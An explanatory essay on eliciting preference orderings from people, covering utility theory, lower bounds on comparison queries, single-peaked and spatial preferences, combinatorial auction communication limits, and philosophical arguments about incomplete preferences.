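# Why It Is Hard to Elicit a Complete Preference Ordering from People, and What It Costs an Artificial Agent to Learn One

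## What is a preference ordering, and what does it mean to elicit one?

A person's preference ordering specifies which outcomes they rank above which others. An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, such as a particular flight or flat, or the state of a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it. Preference elicitation means finding out someone's ordering, or enough of it to act on, usually by asking questions. Economists and philosophers have studied preference orderings since the early twentieth century. Computer scientists took up elicitation because they wanted programs that could make decisions for people.

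Early AI programs worked towards a goal, a fixed target that they either reached or missed. In *Preference Handling*, a tutorial for computer scientists, Brafman and Domshlak explain why a goal is too crude for an agent that acts for someone else. A person shopping for a flight does not know which flights exist. If she asks for a direct flight under $200 and there is none, the agent finds nothing. If she asks for anything under $600, the agent may stop at a ticket for $590 and miss a better one. An agent that knows her preference ordering can choose the best flight it finds. She could also adjust her goal step by step, but only while she is available to answer the agent, so this would not work for a robot on Mars.

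Consumer agents now make such choices with real money. Sataua (2026), in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*, reported for Fortune that Meta's agent Muse browses, chooses and checks out for a shopper, though most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, measured how much worse an agent's recommendations are when it does not start with the shopper's preferences. They had five language models recommend clothes, films and books to simulated shoppers, each with one target item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full preferences at the start. When it had to learn them over five turns of conversation, the shopper ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. Part of that drop came from the simulated shopper, who had to spot the item among five recommendations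 while aware of only some of her own preferences.

### Ordering four holidays

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of someone choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Adding a fourth destination, Dublin, makes the definitions easier to see. Suppose she likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and finds Bangkok and Dublin equally good.

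The basic relation is weak preference, "at least as good as", which logicians write ≽. The other relations follow from it:

- She *strictly prefers* Cardiff to Bangkok if Cardiff ≽ Bangkok holds and Bangkok ≽ Cardiff does not.
- She is *indifferent* between Bangkok and Dublin if the relation holds in both directions.
- If it holds in neither direction, the two outcomes are *incomparable* for her, to use the term in Viappiani, in *Preference Modeling and Preference Elicitation*.

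An ordering is *complete* if, for any two outcomes A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Four holidays make six pairs, so her ordering is complete only if she has a verdict on all six. A verdict can be "equally good" but not "I can't say."

An ordering is *transitive* if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. Transitivity reduces the number of questions we need to ask. Suppose she has said that Cardiff beats Bangkok, Bangkok ties with Dublin, and Dublin beats Amsterdam. Her preferences between the other three pairs follow from these answers.

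The best-known argument that preferences should be transitive is the money pump. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer trades her from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has already paid, and a critic can reject that assumption.

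The word "prefers" has two meanings that matter for elicitation. Economists who follow revealed preference theory treat a preference as a disposition to choose. Preferences in this sense are automatically complete, since a person who has to choose will always pick something. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, which then explains the choice. The judgement is more useful to an agent acting for someone. If she is forced to choose between two holidays she cannot rank, her choice may be arbitrary, and the agent would then wrongly infer that she thinks one holiday is better.

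### What a utility function adds

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For a finite set of outcomes, a utility function that matches the ordering exists if and only if the ordering is complete and transitive. So no single score can represent preferences that leave some outcomes uncompared or that form a cycle.

An *ordinal* utility function represents only the order of preferences. Assigning 0 to Amsterdam, 1 to Bangkok and Dublin, and 2 to Cardiff represents the same order as assigning 0, 99 and 100. This is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain, but not when chance is involved. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one coin toss leads to outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another to outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the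 four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second toss now has the higher average.

A *cardinal* utility function also measures the distances between outcomes. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed to find these distances with gambles. Offer the traveller Bangkok for certain, or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with probability p and otherwise to Amsterdam, and look for the p at which she no longer minds which she gets. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If her answer is p = 3/4, then

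u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

If she had been indifferent between Bangkok and a one-in-ten chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, Bangkok would be only a tenth of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The end points of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, her actual answer puts Bangkok at 4, still three quarters of the way up. The method assumes that she values a lottery by its *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of its prizes weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries work this way if they are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions.

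An agent needs cardinal utilities whenever it takes risks for someone, for instance by booking a cheap connection that she might miss. But even cardinal utilities don't show whether one person wants something more than another person does. Two travellers can give identical answers even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

### How outcomes multiply

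Most decisions involve outcomes with several attributes. A flight, for example, has a price, a departure time and a number of stops. The number of possible outcomes is the product of the number of values each attribute can take, so n yes-or-no attributes give 2ⁿ outcomes. Ten such attributes give 1,024 outcomes, and thirty give more than a billion.

The clothing data that Saracay and colleagues used has 77 features. Even if each could take only two values, they would describe about 1.5 × 10²³ different garments. The catalogue holds 37,570. An agent buying from the catalogue only has to rank those garments, but that is still too many for a person to rank by hand. Brafman and Domshlak conclude that asking a person to state the ordering outright is impractical unless the set of outcomes is very small. The alternative is a compact description that uses regularities, such as preferring blue to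 red in any make of car.

### Kinds of question

The simplest question is the comparison query, such as whether a person would prefer a holiday in Cardiff or Bangkok. It takes little effort to answer but reveals her preference between only those two options. Asking her to rank a list reveals many such preferences at once (six for four holidays), though she has to keep the whole list in mind.

In answer to a scoring or pricing question, a person gives a number, such as a mark out of ten for a flat or the rent she would pay for it. Brafman and Domshlak suspect that most people find it harder to put numbers on outcomes than to rank them. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, an older technique for business decisions, is partway between comparing and scoring. The person says how strongly she favours one option over another, and the analyst codes the answer on a scale from 1 to 9. In an example from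 Chen and Pu's *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods* (2004), someone compares three flats, with rents of 400, 500 and 600, on price alone. She rates the first over the second at 6, the first over the third at 8, and the second over the third at 4. The method converts these answers into weights of 0.754, 0.181 and 0.065 for the three flats.

Gamble questions, like the one about Cardiff and Amsterdam, give cardinal information, and so can questions about trade-offs, which need no lottery. Chen and Pu give an example adapted from an imagined dialogue by the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. A flat hunter cares about the walk to work (0 to 60 minutes) and floor space (10 to 30 square metres). The analyst asks her for a walking time d such that she would give up as much space to cut the walk from 60 minutes to d as to cut it from d to 0. She says about 40, so a 40-minute walk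 scores halfway between the worst and the best. Similar questions fill in the curve of scores for walking time and then the one for space.

She must then answer the hard question of how short the walk would have to be for a flat of 10 square metres to be as good as one of 30 square metres an hour away. She guesses 20 minutes, but feels "awfully woozy about that". The procedure uses this guess to compute weights of 0.61 for distance and 0.39 for size. Her guess is too rough to justify two decimal places. Viappiani likewise complains that the questions in classic elicitation are difficult and the precision is often unnecessary.

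### Three separate costs

A method's query complexity is the number of questions it needs to ask a person, usually in the worst case. The procedure in the flat hunter's dialogue takes at least 5n − 1 questions for n attributes, which is 9 for two attributes and 99 for twenty. How many questions people will tolerate depends on the setting. Brafman and Domshlak expect very little patience from online shoppers, more from people setting up a system they care about, and the most from those who have hired a decision analyst. Saracay and colleagues capped their shopping agents at 20 clarifying questions, a limit they took from earlier estimates of when users give up.

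Sometimes a learner cannot choose its questions and must learn from comparisons that someone else recorded, such as past purchases. Sample complexity is the number of such examples it needs to predict new comparisons well. A recorded example may repeat information the learner already has, whereas a chosen question can target information it lacks. Koriche and Zanuttini (2010), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks*, studied one compact kind of preference model and found that efficient learning requires chosen questions when there are many attributes.

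**Computing time.** A learner may have all the answers it needs and still take too long to find a model that fits them. In *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees*, Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou (2009) proved that learning the same kind of model from a given set of comparisons is intractable, even under several simplifying assumptions. They also found an algorithm that learns such a model efficiently and predicts unseen comparisons accurately if the recorded comparisons meet certain conditions.

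"Intractable" has a technical meaning here, based on terms from complexity theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column, an algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time on a problem with n parts grows no faster than nᵏ for some constant k. With 30 attributes, n² is 900, while 2ⁿ is over a billion. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for solving it could also be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

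In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. As of December 2026, nobody had proved whether fast methods for such problems exist, though most researchers think they do not.

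*PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. They are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and researchers expect them to be harder because there is no known quick way to check a proposed answer in general.

All these labels describe the worst case. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that programs may work fine on the problems people care about even when those problems are hard in theory. A proof that some preference problem is NP-hard therefore does not mean that software will fail to handle one shopper's taste in boots.

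### The whole ordering, or a good choice

An elicitor can try to learn the complete ordering or only enough to make a good decision, which often takes far less effort. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who has to choose among five objects and knows that she prefers A to the rest need not decide how to rank the other four. The agent booking the holiday can stop once it knows that Cardiff beats the other three, though it has to ask another question if Cardiff then sells out. The complete ordering is worth eliciting mainly when the agent will face many different sets of options and cannot return to ask.

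Most systems that aim at a good choice follow a loop that Viappiani describes. The system starts with a belief about the person's utility function and asks questions, updating that belief after each answer, until it meets a stopping rule. Then it recommends the option it currently believes is best. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) treats the stopping point as a trade-off. A user has n yes-or-no preferences about a task, and a language model asks about k of them and guesses the rest. The user's satisfaction depends on how many questions she answers and how close the result is to what she wanted.

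*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also gives a test for when a question is pointless. The agent should act without asking whenever some option is acceptable under every complete ranking that fits what it already knows. For example, a group may be choosing a flat with one comparison still unsettled. If the same flat comes out best whichever way that comparison goes, the agent should take it.

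Current models often misjudge whether to act, ask a question or change the constraints. Li and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 4,320 tasks, some with gaps in the preferences and others with unclear objectives or impossible constraints. Astra chose correctly 92.57% of the time, and 303 of its 321 errors were on tasks where it already had enough information to act. The wording of the prompt accounts for a good part of the problem. On pairs of closely matched tasks, where one called for action and the other for a question or a change to the constraints, Astra got both right in 76.67% of pairs under the original prompts and in 98.33% once the prompt specified what each kind of reply had to contain.

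## How many questions would a complete ordering take?

Suppose a person has a complete ordering with no ties and answers every comparison query truthfully and consistently. To learn the whole ordering, an agent has to sort a list by comparing two items at a time. Computer scientists have studied this problem thoroughly and know a lower limit on the number of comparisons it requires.

Three outcomes have six possible orderings. A comparison query has two possible answers, so two queries can produce only four combinations of answers. At least two of the orderings must therefore lead to the same answers, and the agent cannot tell them apart without a third query.

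The argument works for any number of outcomes. If there are N of them, any of the N could come first, any of the remaining N − 1 second, and so on, so there are N! = N × (N − 1) × … × 1 strict orderings. Each question splits the orderings that are still possible into two groups, one for each answer. The larger group contains at least half of them, and the person's ordering may be in that group every time. After k questions, the agent may therefore still have N!/2ᵏ orderings to choose from. To get down to one, it needs at least

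log₂(N!)

questions in the worst case. Allowing ties would not lower this bound, because the agent would still have to be ready for a person who has none.

For ten outcomes, N! is 3,628,800 and its base-2 logarithm is 21.8, so the agent needs at least 22 questions. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and the answers for the other 23 can follow from transitivity. In a simple insertion method, the agent keeps a ranked list and compares each new outcome with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until its place is clear. This takes at most 25 questions. A more complicated method, which L. R. Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959, takes at most 22.

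Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 1,048,576 outcomes, for which the bound is about 19.5 million questions. A person who answered one every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than nine years. No method could do much better than insertion, which would take at most 19.9 million questions. Even ten attributes, with 1,024 outcomes, need about 8,770 questions, or twelve hours at that pace.

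If all orderings are equally likely, the agent needs at least log₂(N!) questions on average too. Replacing comparisons with other yes-or-no questions doesn't lower this bound. Conitzer (2009), in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, points out that every method of communicating an arbitrary ordering has to convey this much information. Questions with more possible answers do convey more information each. Someone who ranks five outcomes at once gives one of 120 replies, which conveys almost as much information as seven comparisons.

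To get the complete ordering with fewer questions, the agent has to know something about it in advance.

### Options along a line

Suppose an agent has to learn how someone ranks ten thermostat settings, from 16 to 25 degrees. If her favourite is 20, she presumably prefers 21 to 22, and 19 to 18. Preferences are *single-peaked* when the options lie along a line and, of any two on the same side of the favourite, the person prefers the closer one. This leaves open how she ranks options on opposite sides, such as 18 and 23.

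In Conitzer's method, the agent first looks for her favourite setting by asking about the two in the middle, 20 and 21. If she prefers 20, her favourite cannot be 21 or anything warmer, so one answer eliminates half the settings. For m options this search takes at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ questions (the brackets mean rounding up), which is four for ten settings. If her favourite is 20, her second choice must be 19 or 21, so the agent asks which she prefers. If she says 21, her third choice must be 19 or 22. Once the agent has placed every setting on one side of the favourite, it knows the order of those left on the other side. The total is at most m − 2 + ⌈log₂ m⌉ questions, so the number grows only in proportion to the number of options.

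No method can make the number of questions grow more slowly than m, the number of options. Conitzer proves this by considering people who agree on a favourite and differ only in how they rank pairs of options on either side of it. If the favourite is 20, one person may put 19 just above 21, while another puts 21 just above 19. The same goes for 18 and 22, 17 and 23, and so on. An agent can't infer how someone ranks one pair from how they rank the others, so it must ask about each pair, which takes about half as many questions as there are options.

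Counting all the single-peaked orderings gives a slightly higher bound. The worst option must be at one end of the line. Once it is removed, the next worst must be at one end of what remains. There are two choices at each step until only one option is left, so there are 2ᵐ⁻¹ orderings, and identifying one takes at least m − 1 questions. For ten settings, 512 of the about 3.6 million possible orderings are single-peaked.

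The agent can do far better if it knows the exact position of each option and the person ranks them purely by distance from an ideal point. Each answer then shows on which side of a midpoint her ideal lies. In one of Conitzer's examples, five options are at 0.02, 0.42, 0.46, 0.78 and 0.92, and the ideal point, which the elicitor does not know, is 0.52:

- She prefers 0.92 to 0.02, so her ideal is above their midpoint, 0.47.
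- She prefers 0.46 to 0.78, so it is below 0.62.
- She prefers 0.42 to 0.78, so it is below 0.60.

No other pair has its midpoint between 0.47 and 0.60, so these three answers determine the whole ordering. In general, this method takes at most 2⌈log₂ m⌉ questions.

Sometimes the agent does not know the order of the options along the line, such as how voters place candidates from left to right. The first person's ordering could then be anything, so the agent has to sort the options without using the line. It can then use her ordering to question other people who see the candidates along the same line, because any two such people rank the options between their favourites in opposite orders. The agent needs at most 4m − 6 questions for each further person.

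| What the agent can assume | Enough for 10 options | Enough for 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (insertion method) | 25 | 573 |
| Single-peaked, order along the line known | 12 | 105 |
| Single-peaked, one other person's ordering known | 34 | 394 |
| Ranked by distance, exact positions known | 8 | 14 |

With only ten options, using another person's ordering can take more questions than plain insertion. It pays off on longer lists.

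Single-peakedness is most plausible for options that are numbers, such as budgets and temperatures, or places along a road. It is a stronger assumption that people rank options by distance from their favorite. Someone may want as large a budget as possible up to 500 and regard anything above 500 as worse than nothing. Those preferences are single-peaked, but they don't rank budgets by distance from 500. It is less clear that preferences are single-peaked in elections, because a candidate can be left-wing on social issues and right-wing on economic ones, and voters may care about charisma. Conitzer knew of no study that had measured how often voters' preferences are single-peaked.

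### Items on a map

Many items differ in more than one respect. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, studied items that are points in a d-dimensional space, ranked by their distance from a person's ideal point. The agent knows the position of every item but not the ideal point.

With two dimensions, we can picture the items as cafés on a map and a person who always prefers the café closer to her home. Her choice between two cafés shows which side of the line halfway between them she lives on. If we draw this line for every pair of cafés, the lines cut the map into regions, and everyone who lives in the same region has the same ordering. Four cafés typically produce 18 regions, so six of the 24 orderings are impossible. Ten cafés produce 916 regions. A hundred produce about 12 million, which is few enough to lower the minimum number of questions from 525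 to 24. With d dimensions, the number of possible orderings of n items grows roughly as n²ᵈ, so the minimum number of questions grows roughly as 2d log₂ n.

Jamieson and Nowak found a method that comes close to this minimum on average. The agent takes the items in random order and asks the person to compare each new item with the earlier ones, but it skips any question whose answer follows from earlier answers. On the map, it asks only if the halfway line between the two items crosses the area where the person could still live. That area shrinks quickly, so most later questions are unnecessary. If all possible orderings are equally likely, the average number of questions is at most a constant times d log₂ n. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the average never exceeded twice the theoretical minimum.

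The worst case can take many more questions, even on a two-dimensional map. Some layouts include a region with n − 1 sides, and confirming that a person's position is inside it can take n − 1 questions.

The saving also depends on the agent choosing its questions. If the comparisons are chosen at random, the agent can identify a region only if they include the comparison for every line that borders it. A hundred cafés make 4,950 pairs, and an agent that learned the answers for a random half of them would have at most about a one in four chance of being able to work out the whole ordering. An agent that has to rely on someone's past choices could easily be in this position.

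### Valuing bundles in an auction

Research on auctions shows that an agent cannot always avoid most of these questions, even if it only has to make a good decision.

In a *combinatorial auction*, people bid on bundles of items, such as sets of radio licences. The auctioneer cannot find a bundle's value by adding up the values of its items, since a left shoe and a right shoe may be worth far more together than separately. L items form 2ᴸ − 1 bundles, which is over a billion for 30 items. A bidder's *valuation* specifies how much she would pay for each bundle. The auctioneer wants to divide the items so that their total value to the bidders is as high as possible.

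Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that finding the best division of items among bidders can take at least as much communication as describing one bidder's entire valuation. Suppose Ann would pay $30 for a desk, $40 for a chair and $100 for both, while Ben would pay $60 for the desk, $70 for the chair and $100 for both. Every way of dividing the items is worth $100 in total. If Ann valued the desk at $35 instead, the best division would be to give her the desk and Ben the chair, for a total of $105. A small change in her value for the chair could also change which division is best. For any valuation Ann might have, there is a valuation for Ben that makes all the divisions tie. The auctioneer therefore cannot safely ignore any bundle, and with 30 items there are over a billion bundles.

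An auctioneer who accepts an imperfect division may still need a great deal of communication. With two bidders, the auctioneer can secure at least half of the highest possible total value by selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder. But Nisan and Segal showed that any method that guarantees more than half needs communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. For 40 items, they put it at about 16 gigabytes, which would take an average typist 164 years of continuous typing.

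This bound applies even when all bidders are honest, and it is separate from the computing time needed to find the best division. That problem is NP-hard even when the auctioneer knows all the valuations, but by 2006 programs could already solve it for hundreds of items, so Nisan and Segal considered communication the more serious obstacle in practice. They also found probability distributions for which the average communication is exponential, though they did not claim that these distributions are realistic.

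The bound applies when bidders might have almost any valuation, but restricting the valuations can avoid it. If a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another, the auctioneer can find the best division with a polynomial amount of communication, using one price per item. Under the weaker restriction that an item adds less value the more a bidder already has, finding the best division still takes exponential communication. However, the auctioneer can get at least half of the highest possible total value by giving each item in turn to the bidder who gains most from it.

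### What auctioneers can borrow from learning theory

An auctioneer can ask a bidder how much she would pay for a certain bundle (a *value query*) or what she would buy at certain prices (a *demand query*). The two work well together when there are two bidders and one of them values each bundle at the sum of its items' values. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004), in *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, describe a method for this case, which they credit to Nisan. The auctioneer asks the first bidder for the value of each item, then quotes those values as prices to the second bidder. The second bidder should get whatever he would buy at those prices, because he chooses the bundle whose value to him most exceeds its value to the first bidder. With 30 items this takes 31 questions, however complicated the second bidder's valuation is.

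Blum and colleagues compared elicitation with query learning, the study of how many questions it takes to identify an unknown function. In this comparison, a bundle is a list of yes-or-no attributes, one for each item, and a valuation is a function of that list. A value query is a *membership query*, a question about a case that the learner chooses. To learn an ordering, the learner uses comparison queries instead. Learning theorists also use *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a complete model and either learns that it is right or receives a counterexample.

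Dividing the items can be much easier than learning the bidders' valuations. Suppose a collector would pay $100 for a complete set of 30 items but at most $50 for any set with an item missing, and a rival would pay at most $50 for everything. If extra items never reduce a bundle's value, the auctioneer needs only 32 value queries: one to each bidder about the complete set, and 30 to the collector about the sets with one item missing. The auctioneer can then give the collector everything without knowing what she would pay for the other billion bundles.

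Even a valuation that is short to describe can be hard to learn. Blum and colleagues use an example from the learning theorist Dana Angluin, in which a buyer will pay $1 for any bundle that includes a matching pair of shoes. She will also pay $1 for one particular bundle with a single shoe from each pair, but only a question about exactly that bundle reveals this. With 20 pairs, a learner needs over half a million value queries on average to find it. But dividing the shoes between two such buyers takes only a polynomial number of queries.

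Dividing the items is sometimes harder than learning approximately how the bidders value them. In one example, 400 items are arranged in a square grid. One bidder wants any complete row and the other wants any complete column, but they cannot both be satisfied this way because every row crosses every column. Each bidder would also accept one other bundle, and these two bundles split the grid between them. Finding that split also takes over half a million value queries on average. A learner could build approximately correct models of both valuations with far fewer queries, but those models might omit the two bundles the auctioneer needs.

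Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, showed how to turn a learning method into an elicitation method. The auctioneer keeps a provisional model of each bidder's valuation and uses these models to work out the best division and prices at which each bidder should be happy with her share. The auctioneer then asks each bidder whether she would rather buy something else at those prices. If nobody would, the division is the best one, even if the models are still partly wrong. If a bidder names a bundle she prefers, her model must be wrong about that bundle or the one she was assigned. The auctioneer uses value queries to find out which, and the learning method treats the error as a counterexample. Demand queries thus replace equivalence queries, but they must allow a separate price for each bundle, which the demand queries in Blum and colleagues'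 work did not.

The number of questions depends on how long a description each valuation needs. Suppose a bidder wants one of t listed bundles, each with its own value. With m items, Lahaie and Parkes's algorithm needs at most t + 1 equivalence queries and tm membership queries to learn her valuation. For five bundles and 30 items, that is at most six equivalence queries and 150 membership queries. This doesn't contradict Nisan and Segal's bound, which relies on valuations that have no short description. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Someone who values every item at $1, however many she gets, needs over a billion entries in a list of bundles but only 30 terms in a formula made of sums and products. Someone who wants any one item and has no use for a second needs only 30 entries in the list but over a billion terms in the formula.

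### When the assumption is wrong

All these savings, like those from models that score each attribute separately, come from excluding some orderings in advance, and the person's true ordering may be among those excluded. Conitzer gives the example of a very left-wing voter and eight candidates, numbered from left to right. She ranks them from 1 to 8, except that she puts candidate 5, a friend, just ahead of candidate 4. An elicitor that assumes single-peaked preferences first asks her to choose between 4 and 5. She truthfully chooses 5, and the elicitor infers that her favourite is 5 or someone further right. It ends up with the ordering 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 6, 7, 8, which puts her real favourite fifth. All her answers are consistent with single-peaked preferences, so the elicitor cannot detect the mistake from them.

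The elicitor can check the result by asking her to compare each candidate with the next one in the inferred ordering. That takes m − 1 more questions, seven in this case, and three of her answers would contradict the ordering. No shorter check can be certain, because two neighbours can swap places without changing the answer to any other comparison. The check removes most of the advantage of knowing exact positions. With 100 options, an ordering inferred from 14 questions takes 99 more to confirm. If the check fails, the elicitor has to use ordinary sorting instead.

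An assumption can also be roughly right. Jamieson and Nowak took people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were to one another and, for each sound, ranked the others by their similarity to it. They placed the sounds in two dimensions and used a version of their method that compensates for wrong answers with extra questions. It needed answers for 14.5% of the pairs on average, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of pairs. A two-dimensional map based on all the judgements still disagreed with them on 23%, so most of the error came from having too few dimensions or from mistakes in the judgements themselves, rather than from leaving out questions.

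Santi et al. (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, proved that if each of two classes of valuations can be learned with a polynomial number of value queries, so can their union. An auctioneer who knows that a bidder's valuation belongs to one of the two classes therefore doesn't need to know which one. The result does not cover valuations outside both classes.

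## Do people have a complete ordering to report?

All these question counts assume that a person can compare every pair of outcomes. Suppose an agent has recorded no preference for a shopper between a fast, expensive laptop and a slow, cheap one. She may find them equally good, she may be unable to rank them, or the agent may not have asked her yet. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Preference aggregation and elicitation*, write a tie as A = B, an incomparable pair as A ∼ B and an unknown relation as A ? B. The question mark means only that the agent doesn't know the relation, which could turn out to be a strict preference, a tie or an incomparability once the shopper answers.

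The agent should treat these cases differently. If the shopper finds the laptops equally good, the agent can buy either, and if she prefers a third laptop to one of them, she should also prefer it to the other. If the agent has not asked her, it can ask. But if she cannot rank them, asking again won't help, and she may prefer a third laptop to one of them without preferring it to the other.

Elicitation also takes more questions when a person cannot compare some outcomes. If the person has a complete ordering of ten outcomes, an agent can learn it with at most 25 pairwise questions, because it can infer the remaining answers by transitivity. If the person cannot rank any of the ten against any other, no answer implies another, and the agent has to ask about all 45 pairs. For 1,024 outcomes, the number of questions rises from about 9,000 with a complete ordering to 523,776 with none of the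 outcomes comparable.

### A raise that settles nothing

People may shrug when an agent asks which of two options they prefer, either because they find the options equally good or because they cannot rank them. Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have used the *small-improvement argument* to distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a woman has job offers from a law firm and a school. She has thought about both and prefers neither. The law firm then offers another $500 a year. She prefers the better-paid law job to the original one but still does not prefer it to teaching. If she had found the original jobs equally good, transitivity would require her to prefer the better-paid law job to teaching. So she neither preferred one of the original jobs nor found them equally good, which means they were incomparable for her.

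Economists have a similar test. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer may be able to tell whether someone is indifferent or undecided from her choices alone.

Critics of the argument can say that she has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. If she thinks law might suit her much better than teaching, or much worse, $500 is too little to settle the matter. This reply is convincing if she has never taught, but less so if she has spent years in both jobs, because it is then unclear what she has yet to find out. If she is only unsure of her ranking, more information or more thought should eventually give her an answer.

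John Broome and other philosophers have suggested instead that the comparison is vague. If the law firm starts with a very low salary and raises it by $500 at a time, teaching is clearly better for her at first and law is clearly better by the end. In between, it may be neither true nor false that she prefers law, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man of middling height is tall. This challenges the premise that she prefers neither job. It also explains why her preference for teaching seems to fade gradually rather than stop at an exact salary. But even if the comparison is vague, the agent has no complete ordering to elicit, because there is still no definite answer about which job she prefers at the salaries in between.

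She may also have trouble noticing small differences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) distinguishes this from true incomparability. In its model of limited discernment, a person has one utility function but can tell two options apart only if their utilities differ by more than some threshold. If two jobs are within the threshold of each other, a raise worth more than twice the threshold always settles the choice. Limited discernment can therefore explain why a tiny raise doesn't settle her choice, but not why a raise many times larger than the smallest she would notice doesn't settle it either.

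### Preferences with several utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent incomparability. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and showed that, under suitable conditions, there is still a utility function that gives the higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries a person prefers. But one lottery may also have a higher expected utility than another when the person cannot rank them.

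Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions, U. For lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U,

where E[u(p)] is the expected utility of p. If two functions in U disagree about which lottery is better, the person cannot rank them. If U contains only one function, her preferences are complete.

Suppose the woman with the job offers has two utility functions, one that gives more weight to pay and one that gives more weight to free time. She could also work in a shop.

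| Job | Utility with more weight on pay | Utility with more weight on free time |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 5 |
| Teaching | 6 | 9 |
| Shop work | 2 | 1 |

Both functions rank law and teaching above shop work, so she prefers either to the shop. But they rank law and teaching in opposite orders, so those two jobs are incomparable for her. If a raise lifts the law job's scores to 8.5 and 5.2, the job scores higher than the original law job on both functions but still lower than teaching on the second, as in the small-improvement argument. She would prefer law only if the raise lifted its second score above 9.

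She can still rank many gambles. A coin toss between law and shop work has expected utilities of 5 and 3 on her two utility functions, and teaching scores higher on both. The same mathematics also fits the view that her preference is vague and each utility function is one way of making it precise.

Truman Bewley's *Knightian decision theory* attributes incomplete preferences to beliefs instead of tastes. A person has one utility function but several probability distributions, and she prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them. For example, two gambles in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) depend on whether a dictionary's word of the day will be a verb. One pays $11 if it is and $9 if it isn't, and the other pays $2 if it is and $14 if it isn't. Suppose she cares only about the average payment. If the chance of a verb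 is 30%, the averages are $9.60 and $10.40, so the second gamble is better. If it is 40%, they are $9.80 and $9.20, so the first is better. If she can only say that the chance is between 30% and 40%, she cannot rank the gambles.

Bewley also assumed *inertia*, meaning that a person keeps what she has unless an alternative is better under every distribution. Someone who holds either of these gambles would therefore keep it.

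Imprecise tastes can produce the same result even when she knows the odds. If the chance of a verb is exactly one third, the second gamble has the higher average, but someone cautious enough would choose the first. If she is unsure how cautious to be, she may not be able to rank them.

### Does a rational person have to rank everything?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for people who cannot rank some options. Aumann went further. He doubted that rationality requires completeness, and asked whether it is "rational to force decisions in such cases."

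The simplest argument for completeness, from revealed preference theory, is that people have to choose anyway. But such a choice may be arbitrary, so Michael Mandler and other economists model choices and tastes as two separate relations. The choice relation is complete but may be intransitive, while the taste relation is transitive but may leave some options unranked relative to each other.

Another reason to assume completeness is that it keeps the mathematics and the computing simple, as *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) points out.

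Defenders of completeness also have a money-pump argument. Suppose the woman has accepted the better-paid law job. A recruiter offers her the teaching job, and she agrees to swap, since she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her the original law job, and she agrees again for the same reason, which leaves her earning $500 a year less than when she started.

Unlike the stamp collector with cyclic preferences, she has no preference for or against either swap, so she can protect herself by refusing. With Bewley's inertia, she would keep the better-paid law job from the start. She could instead make it a rule to refuse any option worse than one she has already given up. Her choices would then depend on her past. Offered teaching or the original law job, she might take either, but if she had just given up the better-paid law job, she would refuse the original one. A defender of completeness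 may find this arbitrary, though neither choice goes against her preferences.

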